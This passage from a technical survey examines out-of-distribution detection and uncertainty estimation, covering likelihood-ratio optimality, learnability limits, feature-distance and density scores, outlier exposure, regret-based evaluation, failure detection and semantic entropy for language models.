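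The number of networks is a less convincing explanation. The clearest losses for epistemic measures come from ensembles of ten, while the more even results come from ensembles of five. We would expect the reverse if ensemble size were the cause, because small ensembles limit mutual information and make it noisy. But the studies also differ in architecture and training, so this comparison does not rule out some benefit from more networks.

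The distance between the ID and OOD data does not consistently predict which score wins either. With CIFAR-10 as the ID set, mutual information never wins on the far set, SVHN, and wins four of ten comparisons on the near sets. With CIFAR-100, it wins three of five on SVHN and three of five on Tiny ImageNet. Epistemic measures do better on moderately corrupted images, which suggests that they may suit mild changes of style better than new classes. But those images would count as ID in many benchmarks.

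## The ideal score, and why a classifier's uncertainty differs from it

No score described so far has the highest AUROC on every pair of datasets. Someone who knew both the ID and the OOD distribution would not have to choose by experiment, because the likelihood ratio, mentioned earlier, is provably the best score:

r(x) = p_OOD(x) / p_ID(x),

where p_OOD and p_ID are the densities of the two distributions.

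### Why no score beats the likelihood ratio

The proof uses a lemma that the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published in 1933. Let a ratio detector flag x whenever r(x) is above a threshold τ, and let R(x) be 1 if it flags x and 0 otherwise. Suppose another detector flags x with probability C(x) and has a false-positive rate no higher than the ratio detector's.

1. Multiply R(x) − C(x) by p_OOD(x) − τ p_ID(x). If the ratio detector flags x, neither factor is negative. If it does not, neither factor is positive. Either way, the product is at least zero.
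2. Add up the products over all inputs. The p_OOD terms give the ratio detector's lead in true-positive rate. The p_ID terms give τ times the excess of its false-positive rate over the rival's. The lead is therefore at least τ times the excess.
3. The excess is zero or more by assumption, so the lead is too.

The argument works at every threshold, so the ratio's ROC curve is at least as high as any other score's at every false-positive rate. The ratio therefore has the largest possible area under the curve and the best possible FPR95. Paplhám and colleagues add that the ratio remains the ideal score if one instead assigns a penalty to each kind of error, and that only the threshold changes.

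As an example, suppose there are only four kinds of image.

| Kind | Share of ID images | Share of OOD images | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.55 | 11 |

Ranking by the ratio puts D first, then B, C and A, and gives an AUROC of 0.83. Ranking by rarity among ID images puts C above B and lowers the AUROC to 0.80. Kind C is rare in the ID data but even rarer in the OOD data.

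The best order depends on the OOD distribution. If 5% of OOD images were of kind B and 30% of kind C, the ratios for B and C would be 0.17 and 2. The best order would then be D, C, A, B, so no single score is ideal for both OOD sets.

The ratio does not depend on class labels. If the ten CIFAR-10 classes were merged into animals and vehicles, the ideal detector of house numbers would stay the same, but a classifier's uncertainty would change. For example, a photograph that could show a cat or a dog is ambiguous among the ten classes but clearly shows an animal.

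### Ranking without OOD data

Most detectors must be built without knowing p_OOD. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, ask whether enough ID data can make up for this. They call OOD detection learnable under AUC if a single algorithm, given n ID examples, finds a score whose expected AUROC is within ε(n) of the best available. ε(n) must go to zero as n grows and must be the same for every pair of ID and OOD distributions under consideration.

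If every pair of distributions is possible, no algorithm can do this. Suppose half of the ID images are dark and half are bright, and all OOD images are dark. A score that ranks dark images higher orders half of the pairs correctly and ties the rest, for an AUROC of 0.75. If all OOD images are bright instead, the same score has an AUROC of 0.25. The ID data are identical in both cases, so an algorithm can't use them to tell which order to choose. In one of the two cases, any algorithm's AUROC is at least 0.25 below the best possible, however many ID images it gets. Fang and colleagues prove that learning is impossible in this general setting for any set of scores in which two scores order some pair of inputs differently.

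The example relies on some OOD images being of a kind that also occurs in the ID data. Ruling out this overlap does not solve the problem in general. Fang and colleagues prove a second impossibility result for cases where the possible inputs are very numerous compared with the flexibility of the set of scores, measured by its VC dimension. Without overlap, they find that a large enough neural network makes ranking learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are about 10^7,398 possible images of the size used in CIFAR-10, so the guarantee is of little practical use.

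A gap between the ID and OOD inputs helps more than a lack of overlap alone. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, study the share of wrong decisions instead of AUC, and let the amount of data needed depend on the ID distribution. They show that even under this weaker requirement, a lack of overlap is not enough, but a gap wider than a known distance τ is. A detector can then accept every input within τ of a training example and flag all others. It never accepts an OOD input, and its false-positive rate goes to zero as the training set grows. A yes-or-no detector that flags every OOD input has an AUROC of one minus half its false-positive rate, so this detector's AUROC approaches 1.

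For photographs, it is hard to find a distance for which such a gap exists. Distances between raw pixels don't reliably reflect what the images show, and distances between a network's activations depend on what the network has learned. Fang and colleagues note that near OOD data may overlap with ID data, in which case their impossibility results can apply. They conclude that we should not expect one detection algorithm to work everywhere.

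### The question a classifier answers

Li and colleagues argue that detectors built on ordinary classifiers have a more specific problem. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Training rewards a classifier for telling its own classes apart. Its probabilities answer the question of which label applies, and its features only need to support that choice.
2. An ID image can be ambiguous. The classifier should then be uncertain, although the image is not OOD.
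3. An OOD image can produce a confident prediction. A network that distinguishes cats from dogs may confidently label an airplane as a dog if the airplane has features that separated dogs from cats in training.
4. Some ID and OOD images produce nearly the same features, and therefore nearly the same logits. Any score computed from those features or logits is nearly the same for both.
5. Some errors will therefore remain, whichever score one computes from the network.

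Ambiguous ID images and confident mistakes on OOD images show that uncertainty is an imperfect score, but another function of the same features might still separate ID from OOD images. Showing that the errors are unavoidable requires the overlap in step 4.

Let z be the features that the network computes from an image. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no score based on z can have a higher AUROC than the ratio p_OOD(z)/p_ID(z). A detector that uses z can fall short of the ideal score for images because z lacks the necessary information, or because ID data alone do not determine this ratio. A better formula for the score can help only with the second problem.

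### Tests on ImageNet

Li and colleagues tested ambiguous ID images using ImageNet photographs that human annotators had given more than one label, such as scenes with several objects. Across five networks, uncertainty was much higher on these photographs than on other ImageNet images. The AUROC for separating the multi-label photographs from the new classes in the ImageNet-OOD test set was only about 0.6.

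Photographs of striped surfaces from the Textures dataset served as OOD images that receive confident predictions. The networks were about as confident on these as on ImageNet photographs, and softmax confidence, entropy, maximum logit and energy all performed close to chance at telling the two sets apart.

Both tests use subsets chosen to be especially hard for uncertainty scores, so they show that the failures exist but not how common they are. A broader comparison covers 14 networks and three complete OOD sets. At a threshold that accepted 95% of ID images, softmax confidence accepted 66.5% of OOD images on average. This error rate is high, but lower than the 95% expected from a random score.

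The results for text are worse. Li and colleagues tested a language model trained on Multi-NLI, a dataset in which the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. At the same threshold, the uncertainty scores accepted 95% to 96% of examples from another dataset, SNLI, no better than chance. But SNLI has the same three labels and differs mainly in where its sentences come from. A model that handles both datasets correctly need not be uncertain about SNLI, and many researchers would count its examples as ID.

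To estimate how well a network's features could separate ID from OOD images, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, on the features of both and tested it on other images from the same sources. An ordinary detector has no access to the OOD training images. On ImageNet-OOD, the oracle's AUROC was still more than five points below perfect for the largest network, a vision transformer pre-trained on internet-scale data. The oracle outperformed all six ordinary detectors for every network tested.

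The oracle's shortfall, which Li and colleagues call irreducible error, is better treated as an upper limit on that error, because a nonlinear classifier might separate images that a linear one cannot. The gap between the oracle and the ordinary detectors is firmer evidence, and it shows that the features contain useful information that the scores do not capture.

In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) finds a similar gap with a different signal, 77 numbers that describe how a network's output changes when parts of it are switched off. In 19 settings, a linear classifier trained with OOD labels had AUROCs of 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector trained on ID data alone closed the gap. For newsgroup posts about Mac hardware, the linear classifier reached 0.88, while the other detectors stayed between 0.51 and 0.60.

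A gap of this kind can also come from a mistake in the benchmark. In an earlier test on scanned documents, Balachandran used memos as the OOD class, although the network had trained on them. The labelled classifier separated the memos perfectly, but the detector based on the 77 numbers had an AUROC of 0.326. After Balachandran removed the memos from the training data and retrained the network, the detector's AUROC rose to 0.911.

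### Larger networks

One reply to Li and colleagues is that better networks learn richer features, which leaves less overlap. Their results partly support this. On ImageNet-OOD, a ResNet-50 using softmax confidence accepted 77% of OOD images, while the largest transformer accepted 56%. With maximum logit, the figures were 80% and 45%. Across 54 networks, the AUROC of softmax confidence generally rose with ImageNet accuracy.

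Pre-training can also make the OOD classes less new to a network. The images in ImageNet-OOD come from ImageNet-21K, a larger collection on which some of the networks had trained before learning the usual 1,000 classes. These networks had much higher AUROCs than others of similar accuracy. Their advantage may be useful in practice, but it does not show that they would detect classes absent from both stages of training.

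Simple scores can succeed on benchmarks without contradicting the theory, because an impossibility result covers the worst pair of distributions in some set, and a benchmark contains only a few pairs. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical methods may work because real data and the usual benchmarks have convenient properties. Li and colleagues' argument is therefore a good reason to distrust an untested detector, but not to discard one that works on OOD data like the data expected in use.

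### More data and epistemic uncertainty

Li and colleagues argue that measuring disagreement between models does not avoid the problem, because the epistemic uncertainty it captures is still uncertainty about labels. Models should disagree most where they lack training data, but epistemic uncertainty also shrinks as ID data accumulate, whereas the likelihood ratio does not.

They tested this by fitting a new last layer for three classes (airplane, dog and truck) on the features of a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. They used a Laplace approximation to get a distribution over that layer's weights. As the training set grew, the distribution narrowed and OOD detection got worse, approaching the performance of a single set of weights.

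The plots for this experiment show the softmax confidence of the averaged prediction. Averaging nearly identical models has little effect, so any advantage over a single model had to disappear. Mutual information could give a different result. If more data divided every image's mutual information by ten, the images would stay in the same order and the AUROC would not change. More data lowers the AUROC only if mutual information shrinks unevenly or becomes too small to estimate reliably.

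The theoretical limit is also less clear for a whole network than for a last layer on fixed features. Two networks with different weights can make the same predictions on every ID image but different predictions on images of house numbers, and training on more ID images may not remove that difference.

### Distances between features

Another approach ignores the predicted probabilities and measures how far an image's features are from those of the training images. The Mahalanobis score does this with the average features μ_c of each class c and a covariance matrix Σ that all classes share:

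s(x) = min over c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c).

The inverse covariance rescales each direction by how much the ID features vary along it. Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1 within each class. An image one unit from the nearest class average along the first feature scores 1, while an image only half a unit away along the second scores 25.

Distance-based scores fail when the features of OOD inputs overlap with those of the training classes. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on only the airplanes, cats and trucks in CIFAR-10, and it classified them with 95% accuracy. With dogs as the OOD class, the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537. A model can tell cats from airplanes and trucks without the features that distinguish cats from dogs, and the dogs' features fell almost entirely among those of the cats.

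The score can also fail even when the features contain the information needed to detect OOD inputs, because many feature directions are irrelevant to the task. For networks trained on ImageNet, Li and colleagues used OOD images to choose how many principal components of the features to keep, which raised the AUROC by more than ten points on average. But components that helped detect ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on Textures and iNaturalist, a set of photographs of plants and animals.

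*Decomposing Representations for Deterministic Uncertainty Estimation* (Huang, van Amersfoort and Gal, 2021) compares the standard, marginal and relative versions of the score, using a network trained on CIFAR-10. The marginal version fits one Gaussian to all classes together. The relative version subtracts the marginal score from the standard one, which removes much of the variation unrelated to class.

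| Version | AUROC, SVHN | AUROC, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.0% | 75.8% |
| Marginal | 96.1% | 60.1% |
| Relative | 95.4% | 91.0% |
| Sum of two separate distances | 98.4% | 90.0% |

House numbers differ from CIFAR-10 photographs in general appearance, so feature directions unrelated to class help detect them. CIFAR-100 images look similar to CIFAR-10 photographs and differ mainly in the directions that distinguish classes. For the last row, Huang and colleagues split the features into a part that predicts the class and a part that does not, computed a distance for each part and added the two. The sum detects both sets well, but it still relies on a guess about how OOD images will differ from ID images.

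Adding a distance to softmax confidence is another compromise. Li and colleagues found that this helped some networks on Textures but had no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD.

### Density models

A generative model can estimate p_ID(x) directly, and low density can be used to flag an image as OOD. This score uses only the denominator of the likelihood ratio, which amounts to assuming that p_OOD is the same for every possible image. Bitterwolf and colleagues show that a perfect density model ranks images exactly as a perfect classifier trained to tell ID images from uniform random noise would. There is little reason to expect that ranking to work well when the OOD images are photos of house numbers.

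*Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (Zhang and Wischik, 2022) discusses a well-known failure that Nalisnick and colleagues found. A generative model trained on CIFAR-10 assigned higher density to images of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 test photographs. Treating low density as a sign of OOD therefore puts most pairs in the wrong order, and the AUROC falls below 0.5.

This can happen even with a perfect model. Let ID values come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and OOD values from one with the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.5. The OOD values cluster around 0, where the ID density is highest. Using low density as the score gives an AUROC of (2/π) arctan(0.5), or 0.30. The likelihood ratio is also highest at 0, so the ideal detector ranks values in the opposite order and has an AUROC of 0.70.

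Small differences add up in high dimensions. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers. If these were independent draws from N(0, 1), and OOD images had a standard deviation only 2% smaller, the AUROC would be about 0.13. Real pixels are not independent, but the example shows why smooth images with little contrast can get high densities. Nalisnick and colleagues explained their result similarly, noting that house numbers have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 photographs but vary less.

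An image can also have high density even when similar images are rare. For example, the density of a high-dimensional normal distribution is greatest at its centre, but almost all samples lie in a thin shell far from it.

Li and colleagues use another pair of distributions to show that a better density model can be a worse detector. ID values come from N(0, 1) and OOD values from N(2, 1). The likelihood ratio is exp(2x − 2), which rises with x, so the ideal detector flags large values. By the Gaussian formula, its AUROC is Φ(√2), or 0.921.

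Now fit a model N(μ, 1) to the ID data and flag values with low density, which are those far from μ. An OOD value y is farther from μ than an ID value x when (y − x)(y + x − 2μ) is positive. The two factors are independent normal variables, so the AUROC is

ab + (1 − a)(1 − b), where a = Φ(√2) and b = Φ(√2(1 − μ)).

The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true ID distribution to the model is μ²/2, and a lower value means a better density model.

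| Mean of the model, μ | Divergence from the ID distribution | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.500 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.855 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 0.919 |
| −2 | 2 | 0.921 |

The correct model, with μ = 0, gives an AUROC of only 0.855 because it also flags large negative values, which are almost always ID. Moving μ to the left makes the model worse but the detector better, since distance from μ then rises with x over nearly the whole range of the data. As μ goes to −∞, the detector approaches the ideal while the divergence grows without bound. Moving μ to 1 worsens the model exactly as much as moving it to −1, but makes the detector useless.

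Li and colleagues found the same conflict in real features. The Mahalanobis score corresponds to a density model with one Gaussian per class. When they gradually replaced its covariance with the identity matrix, the model fitted ImageNet features less well, but its AUROC on ImageNet-OOD rose steadily. One explanation for results like this, from Balachandran, is that dividing by the covariance shrinks differences along directions where ID features vary a lot, and the useful signal may be in those directions.

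Density also depends on how the data are represented. If x is uniform between 0 and 1, its density is constant, so every value gets the same score. Squaring x loses no information, but the density of x² is lower at larger values, so those values look more OOD. The likelihood ratio does not change, because squaring x multiplies the in-distribution and OOD densities by the same factor.

Zhang and Wischik point out that many fixes for density models are likelihood ratios with a stand-in for p_OOD. One method divides by the density from a second model, trained on ID images altered to keep the background but lose the object. Another corrects for how well an image compresses, which amounts to using a stand-in that favours simple images. For text, *FLatS* (2023) bases its stand-in on a public corpus such as Wikipedia. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution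 Detection* (2025) instead uses features from outlier images.

Zhang and Wischik also interpret softmax entropy as a likelihood ratio, in which a density proportional to p_ID(x) exp(H(x)) stands in for the OOD density. One can construct such a density for almost any score, so the interpretation helps only if the resulting distribution resembles the OOD inputs that the detector will receive.

### Training on outliers

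Outlier exposure is the equal-probability training described earlier, using outlier images in place of samples from the OOD distribution. After this training, the classifier's uncertainty partly reflects whether an image is OOD.

Bitterwolf and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, with images from OpenImages, a large photograph collection, as the outliers. They also trained a binary classifier to separate CIFAR-10 from OpenImages, sharing most of its network with an ordinary ten-class classifier. The binary classifier's output estimates q, the probability that an image is ID. The last column of the table gives q times the largest class probability. Each value is the percentage of OOD images accepted at a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, so lower is better.

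| OOD set | Ordinary training | Outlier exposure | Binary classifier | Binary classifier × class probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenImages | 63.7 | 3.5 | 0.04 | 0.6 |
| SVHN | 47.9 | 9.6 | 4.7 | 8.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.4 | 54.1 | 77.5 | 58.8 |

On OpenImages, the binary classifier is nearly perfect, as one would expect from the Neyman–Pearson lemma when training and test outliers come from the same source. On CIFAR-100, it does worse than softmax confidence from ordinary training, but multiplying its output by the class probability makes it slightly better. Label uncertainty can therefore be useful when the OOD inputs differ from the training outliers, even though it measures uncertainty about an input's class, not whether the input is OOD.

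Outlier exposure helps only slightly on CIFAR-100. For a network trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on CIFAR-10, it raised the share of OOD images accepted from 80.6% to 84.6%. Zhang and Wischik suspect that auxiliary images work well on many benchmarks because they resemble or overlap with the OOD test sets.

Adding an explicit class for outliers has the same weakness. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It detected bottles and cans as OOD but often missed hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to cups.

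Outlier exposure can also lower accuracy. In the CIFAR-10 experiment of Li and colleagues, it improved detection on most OOD sets with new classes, though not on MNIST. But it lowered accuracy by more than 10% on images that showed familiar classes in a different style or with added noise. A hospital that buys a new scanner may want its classifier to handle the new images, and training the classifier to be uncertain about anything unfamiliar makes that harder.

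### When the aim is to catch mistakes

Some users care more about whether the prediction is right than about where the input came from. Paplhám and colleagues note that if all inputs are ID, the ideal score for rejecting likely errors is the expected loss of the prediction. When each prediction counts as either right or wrong, this is the probability of error, which can be estimated from softmax confidence.

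When some inputs are OOD, the ideal score combines both questions. Let q again be the probability that an input is ID, and let c be the probability that the predicted class is right if the input is ID. Every prediction on an OOD input is wrong, so the prediction is right with probability qc, and the ideal score is 1 − qc. This score gives the ranking in the last column of the table above if the network estimates both probabilities well.

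Suppose a blurred photograph has q = 0.99 and c = 0.5, while a house number has q = 0.6 and c = 0.9. The house number is more likely to be OOD, but the blurred photograph is more likely to lead to a mistake (probability 0.505 against 0.46). Ranking the photograph as more uncertain is right for someone deciding which predictions to check, but an OOD benchmark would count it as an error.

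## Whether a high AUROC shows good uncertainty estimates

Papers on uncertainty often report an OOD AUROC as evidence that a method estimates epistemic uncertainty well. The reasoning is that a model should be more uncertain about inputs unlike its training data.

However, a score can have a high AUROC without being a good uncertainty estimate. Suppose a score is 1 for every house number and 0 for every CIFAR-10 photograph. Its AUROC is 1, but it gives the same value to a frog that the network classifies reliably and one that it is about to misclassify. A detector that reacted only to cropping or image compression could produce such scores. Good estimates can also have a low AUROC if the model's predictions are as reliable on the OOD data as on in-distribution data, as a language model's might be on the SNLI sentences in the previous section. Hofman and colleagues add that AUROC reflects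 both the properties of an uncertainty measure and the kind of shift in the test, without separating the two.

### Regret

Testing the inference requires a measure of epistemic uncertainty that does not depend on OOD data. Paplhám and colleagues use regret, which is a prediction's expected loss minus the expected loss of the best possible prediction. Let p be the true class probabilities for an image and q the model's. Under log loss, the model's expected loss is

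−Σ pₖ log qₖ = H(p) + KL(p‖q).

The best possible prediction is p itself, with an expected loss of H(p), so the regret is KL(p‖q).

Suppose an image is equally likely to show a cat or a dog, and the model gives each a probability of one half. The expected loss is 0.69 nats, but no other prediction would lower it, so the regret is 0. A second image certainly shows a cat, and the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.55. The expected loss is lower, at 0.60 nats, but all of it is regret, because giving "cat" a probability of 1 would reduce the loss to 0.

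Regret depends on the loss. If the true probability of "cat" is 0.9 and the model's is 0.55, the regret is 0.29 nats under log loss and 0.245 under Brier loss. Under zero-one loss it is 0, because the model still picks the more probable class.

Mutual information estimates regret under log loss. It is the average of KL(pₘ‖q) over the models, and each of these divergences is the regret of the averaged prediction q if model m is right. Mutual information is therefore the expected regret under the learner's beliefs, which can be wrong. For example, if every model gives (0.99, 0.01) and the true probabilities are even, the mutual information is 0 but the regret is 1.61 nats.

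### Ranking fourteen methods

Ordinary datasets have one label per image, which is not enough to estimate p. Paplhám and colleagues used datasets in which many people had labelled each image, and treated the proportion of people who gave each answer as its true probability. CIFAR-10H provides about fifty labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The DCIC collection contains eight real datasets on subjects such as plankton and tree species, and APPA-REAL contains photographs of faces with people's guesses of each person's age.

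They tested fourteen uncertainty methods, using each method's epistemic estimate as the score:

1. Accept the share of test images with the lowest scores.
2. Average the regret of the accepted images.
3. Repeat for every possible share and average the results.
4. Rescale the result so that 0 is the best possible order and 1 is a random one.

They then ranked the methods by this regret area and by OOD AUROC. The table shows six of them on CIFAR-10H, with ranks in brackets.

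| Method | AUROC, near OOD | AUROC, far OOD | Regret area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.902 (1) | 0.929 (2) | 0.478 (8) |
| Feature density | 0.899 (2) | 0.935 (1) | 0.438 (5) |
| Evidential network | 0.861 (5) | 0.891 (6) | 0.153 (1) |
| SWAG | 0.822 (11) | 0.836 (12) | 0.246 (2) |
| SNGP | 0.816 (12) | 0.852 (11) | 0.370 (3) |
| NatPN | 0.256 (14) | 0.219 (14) | 1.858 (14) |

SWAG fits a Gaussian to the weights that training passes through and samples networks from it. Evidential networks and NatPN each use a single network that outputs a distribution over class probabilities.

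Across all fourteen methods, the rank correlation between regret and OOD detection was 0.18 for the near sets and 0.04 for the far sets. Without NatPN, which came last on everything, the correlations computed from the listed ranks fall to −0.03 and −0.20. Random variation between training runs does not explain the disagreement, because the regret rankings from two different seeds correlated at 0.93.

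The other datasets gave more mixed results. Paplhám and colleagues left out three DCIC datasets with unstable regret rankings, and the correlations on the remaining five ranged from −0.05 to 0.52, with a median of 0.21. On APPA-REAL, the correlation was 0.64 for near OOD images (drawings, dolls and animals with detectable faces) and 0.47 for far ones. With only fourteen methods, a rank correlation has to be above about 0.54 to be significant at the 5% level, so an experiment of this size could easily miss a moderate relationship.

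The rankings can differ even when both scores are perfect. Paplhám and colleagues showed this by fitting a curve to data from a known function, which let them compute the ideal score for each task exactly. The ideal OOD score was highest where training data were sparse, while regret was highest where the fitted curve was wrong. When each score was used to flag a fifth of the inputs, at most 35% of the flagged inputs were flagged by both.

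### How much the regret test can settle

Paplhám and colleagues list several limits. People's answers only approximate the true probabilities. They used one network architecture per dataset and three seeds (five on APPA-REAL). Their regret also includes every source of avoidable error, such as a network too simple for the task or training that stopped at a poor solution. More data would not necessarily remove those errors, so regret is broader than epistemic uncertainty in the usual sense.

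They also measured regret only on ID images, which limits what the results show. A house number has no true probabilities over the ten CIFAR-10 classes, and a drawing of a dog has no apparent human age, so regret is undefined for many OOD inputs. The results are evidence against the claim that a method with a high OOD AUROC will also find the ID images on which the model could do better. Someone who wants epistemic uncertainty to be high on unfamiliar inputs can accept all of these results and still use OOD detection to test for that.

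Rankings by regret also depend on the loss. On CIFAR-10H, the rankings under log, Brier and zero-one loss had pairwise correlations of only 0.25 to 0.44. The zero-one regret ranking correlated more strongly with near OOD detection, at 0.53, than with either of the other regret rankings. A claim that a method estimates epistemic uncertainty well therefore has to specify the loss as well as the task.

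*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) had already found that methods specialise. It compared eighteen methods on ImageNet and nineteen on CIFAR-10. For ImageNet, the OOD images were ordinary test images with moderate corruptions such as noise and blur. The Mahalanobis score detected these best, but it could not distinguish correct from incorrect predictions on clean images, and it was uncorrelated with how much human annotators disagreed. Its lead in OOD detection also disappeared when the corruptions were one level stronger, probably because it was the only method trained on the exact level used in the main test.

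Mucsányi and colleagues also found that the aleatoric and epistemic parts of the entropy decomposition had a rank correlation of at least 0.78 for every method they tested on ImageNet. They concluded that the two parts measure largely the same thing. Paplhám and colleagues object that the true quantities can also be correlated, because models often do worst on ambiguous images. On CIFAR-10H, the true noise and the regret had a correlation of 0.87. The objection is weaker for ImageNet, where Mucsányi and colleagues estimated that the data accounted for a correlation of at most 0.45.

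### Detecting wrong predictions

On CIFAR-10H, regret and total expected loss ranked the images almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99. The regret test there was therefore close to failure detection, the task of finding inputs that a classifier gets wrong. The AUROC for failure detection uses the same pairwise formula, but replaces OOD inputs with misclassified inputs and ID inputs with correctly classified ones.

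Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* that papers on OOD detection often state failure detection as their purpose but then test something else. In one example, a classifier trained to distinguish apes from bears is shown an image of a breed of ape absent from its training data. If it correctly labels the image "ape", flagging the image prevents no mistake, but an OOD benchmark could still count the flag as a success.

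In the opposite case, the model misclassifies an ID image. Flagging that image is useful, but the flag counts as a false positive. An example with six images can show the effect.

| Image | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|
| ID, right prediction | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| ID, right prediction | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| ID, right prediction | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| ID, wrong prediction | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| OOD | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| OOD | 0.7 | 0.9 |

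| Task | AUROC, score A | AUROC, score B |
|---|---|---|
| OOD against ID | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Wrong against right, ID images only | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Wrong or OOD against right | 1.00 | 0.78 |

Score B is the perfect OOD detector, yet it gives the misclassified image a lower score than two of the three correctly classified images. Score A misranks pairs in the OOD test only because it ranks the misclassified image above the OOD images. Score A is the better choice for someone who wants to avoid acting on wrong predictions.

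### Rejecting mistakes and OOD inputs together

*Augmenting the Softmax with Additional Confidence Scores for Improved Selective Classification* (Xia and Bouganis, 2024) recommends the task in the last row of the table when the goal of OOD detection is to avoid bad predictions. In that case, the system should reject both misclassified ID images and OOD images, and it does not need to distinguish between them.

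They trained a ResNet-50 on 200 ImageNet classes, and it misclassified 19% of ID test images. The table gives AUROCs against correctly classified ID images, averaged over five training runs. The OOD column is also averaged over ten OOD sets.

| Score | ID mistakes | OOD images |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 90.4% | 91.5% |
| Energy | 82.1% | 92.7% |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 68.6% | 90.2% |
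| Confidence combined with distance | 90.4% | 93.0% |

Energy is slightly better than softmax confidence at detecting OOD images but much worse at detecting misclassified ID images. Part of that weakness raises its AUROC in an ordinary OOD test, because fewer misclassified ID images get mixed up with OOD images if their scores are similar to those of correctly classified ones.

By the rule for mixtures, the AUROC for the joint task is the average of the two columns, weighted by the shares of mistakes and OOD images among the inputs to reject. Energy beats confidence on this measure only if ID mistakes make up less than about 13% of those inputs. With an ID error rate of 19%, this requires more than 57% of all inputs to be OOD. Xia and Bouganis also let users set the relative penalty for the two kinds of error, and a high penalty for ID mistakes also favours confidence.

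The last row of the table combines softmax confidence c with a second number d, which is lower for images that look unfamiliar. Here d is the negative of the distance to the tenth-nearest training example. With the sign turned so that higher means reject, the combined score is

(1 − c) × [1 + exp(−b(d − a))].

The constant a is three standard deviations below the average of d on ID data, and b is one divided by that standard deviation. For an image with an average d, the bracket is 1.05, so the score nearly equals one minus the confidence. At three standard deviations below the average the bracket is 2, and at six it is 21. The distance therefore changes the ranking mainly for images that look very unfamiliar. On the OOD set closest to the training classes, the AUROC was 85.6% with or without the distance.

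### Risk and coverage

Even in failure detection, AUROC can rise while the classifier becomes less accurate, because some uncertainty methods change the classifier's predictions and therefore which mistakes it makes. Suppose a classifier makes 10 mistakes on 100 images, and each mistake has a higher uncertainty score than 80% of the correct predictions, so the AUROC is 0.80. A second method adds 10 mistakes that score higher than every correct prediction. If the original mistakes still score higher than 80% of the correct predictions, the AUROC rises to 0.90 while the error rate doubles.

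The results of Mucsányi and colleagues suggest that this happens in practice. Evidential networks were clearly better than most other methods at separating right from wrong predictions by AUROC, but they lost this advantage on a measure that also counted their classifiers' lower accuracy. Similarly, the evidential network in the regret experiment was best at ordering its own regret, but before rescaling, its regret area was the largest of all fourteen methods.

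Jaeger and colleagues therefore recommend the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), introduced earlier. It averages the risk, which is the error rate among accepted inputs, over all levels of coverage, which is the share of inputs accepted. A lower AURC is better. In the six-image example, counting OOD images as errors, the risks for score A are 0, 0, 0, 1/4, 2/5 and 3/6, so its AURC is 0.19. The risks for score B are 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, 2/5 and 3/6, so its AURC is 0.33.

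With six inputs, an error in first place adds 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/6 = 2.45 to the sum of the risks, while an error in last place adds only 1/6. Hofman and colleagues use these weights to prove that ordering inputs by expected loss is best for this measure too. Expected loss corresponds to total uncertainty, so they question using such a curve to judge a measure of epistemic uncertainty. A perfect estimate of regret would put an ambiguous image early in the order even if the classifier had a 50% chance of misclassifying it.

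Jaeger and colleagues compared methods from several research fields on ID images, corrupted images, new subclasses of known classes, and new classes. For tests with new classes, they left out misclassified ID images, so flagging them did not affect a detector's score. Plain softmax confidence performed best overall. Many newer methods had looked better in tests that covered only one source of failure or included few competing methods.

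### Answers from language models

Researchers also use AUROC to evaluate uncertainty scores for language models, usually with wrong answers as the positive class. A common score is semantic entropy. The model answers the same question several times, a program groups the answers by meaning, and the score is the entropy of the distribution of answers across the groups.

On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, *LProp* (2026) reports an AUROC for semantic entropy of 0.75 with the model Qwen3 and 0.83 with Qwen2.5. The paper's own estimator reaches 0.81 and 0.90. When the 30% of Qwen3's answers with the highest uncertainty scores are rejected, 80.6% of the remaining answers are correct with semantic entropy and 83.4% with the new estimator.

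These AUROCs measure how well a score separates wrong answers from right ones on one set of questions. They do not involve OOD inputs, and a model can be wrong about an ordinary question. They also do not show that semantic entropy works better for Qwen2.5 than for Qwen3, because the two models make different mistakes. Comparing the scores with each other is sound because *LProp* applies them all to the same answers.

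According to *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025), much of this literature aims to measure epistemic uncertainty but rarely states that aim. A high AUROC against correctness is weak evidence that a score measures epistemic uncertainty, because a model's answers can vary for reasons other than ignorance. For example, if a model is asked for one of the two main factions in the English Civil War and names each half the time, its answers have an entropy of 0.69 nats but are always right.

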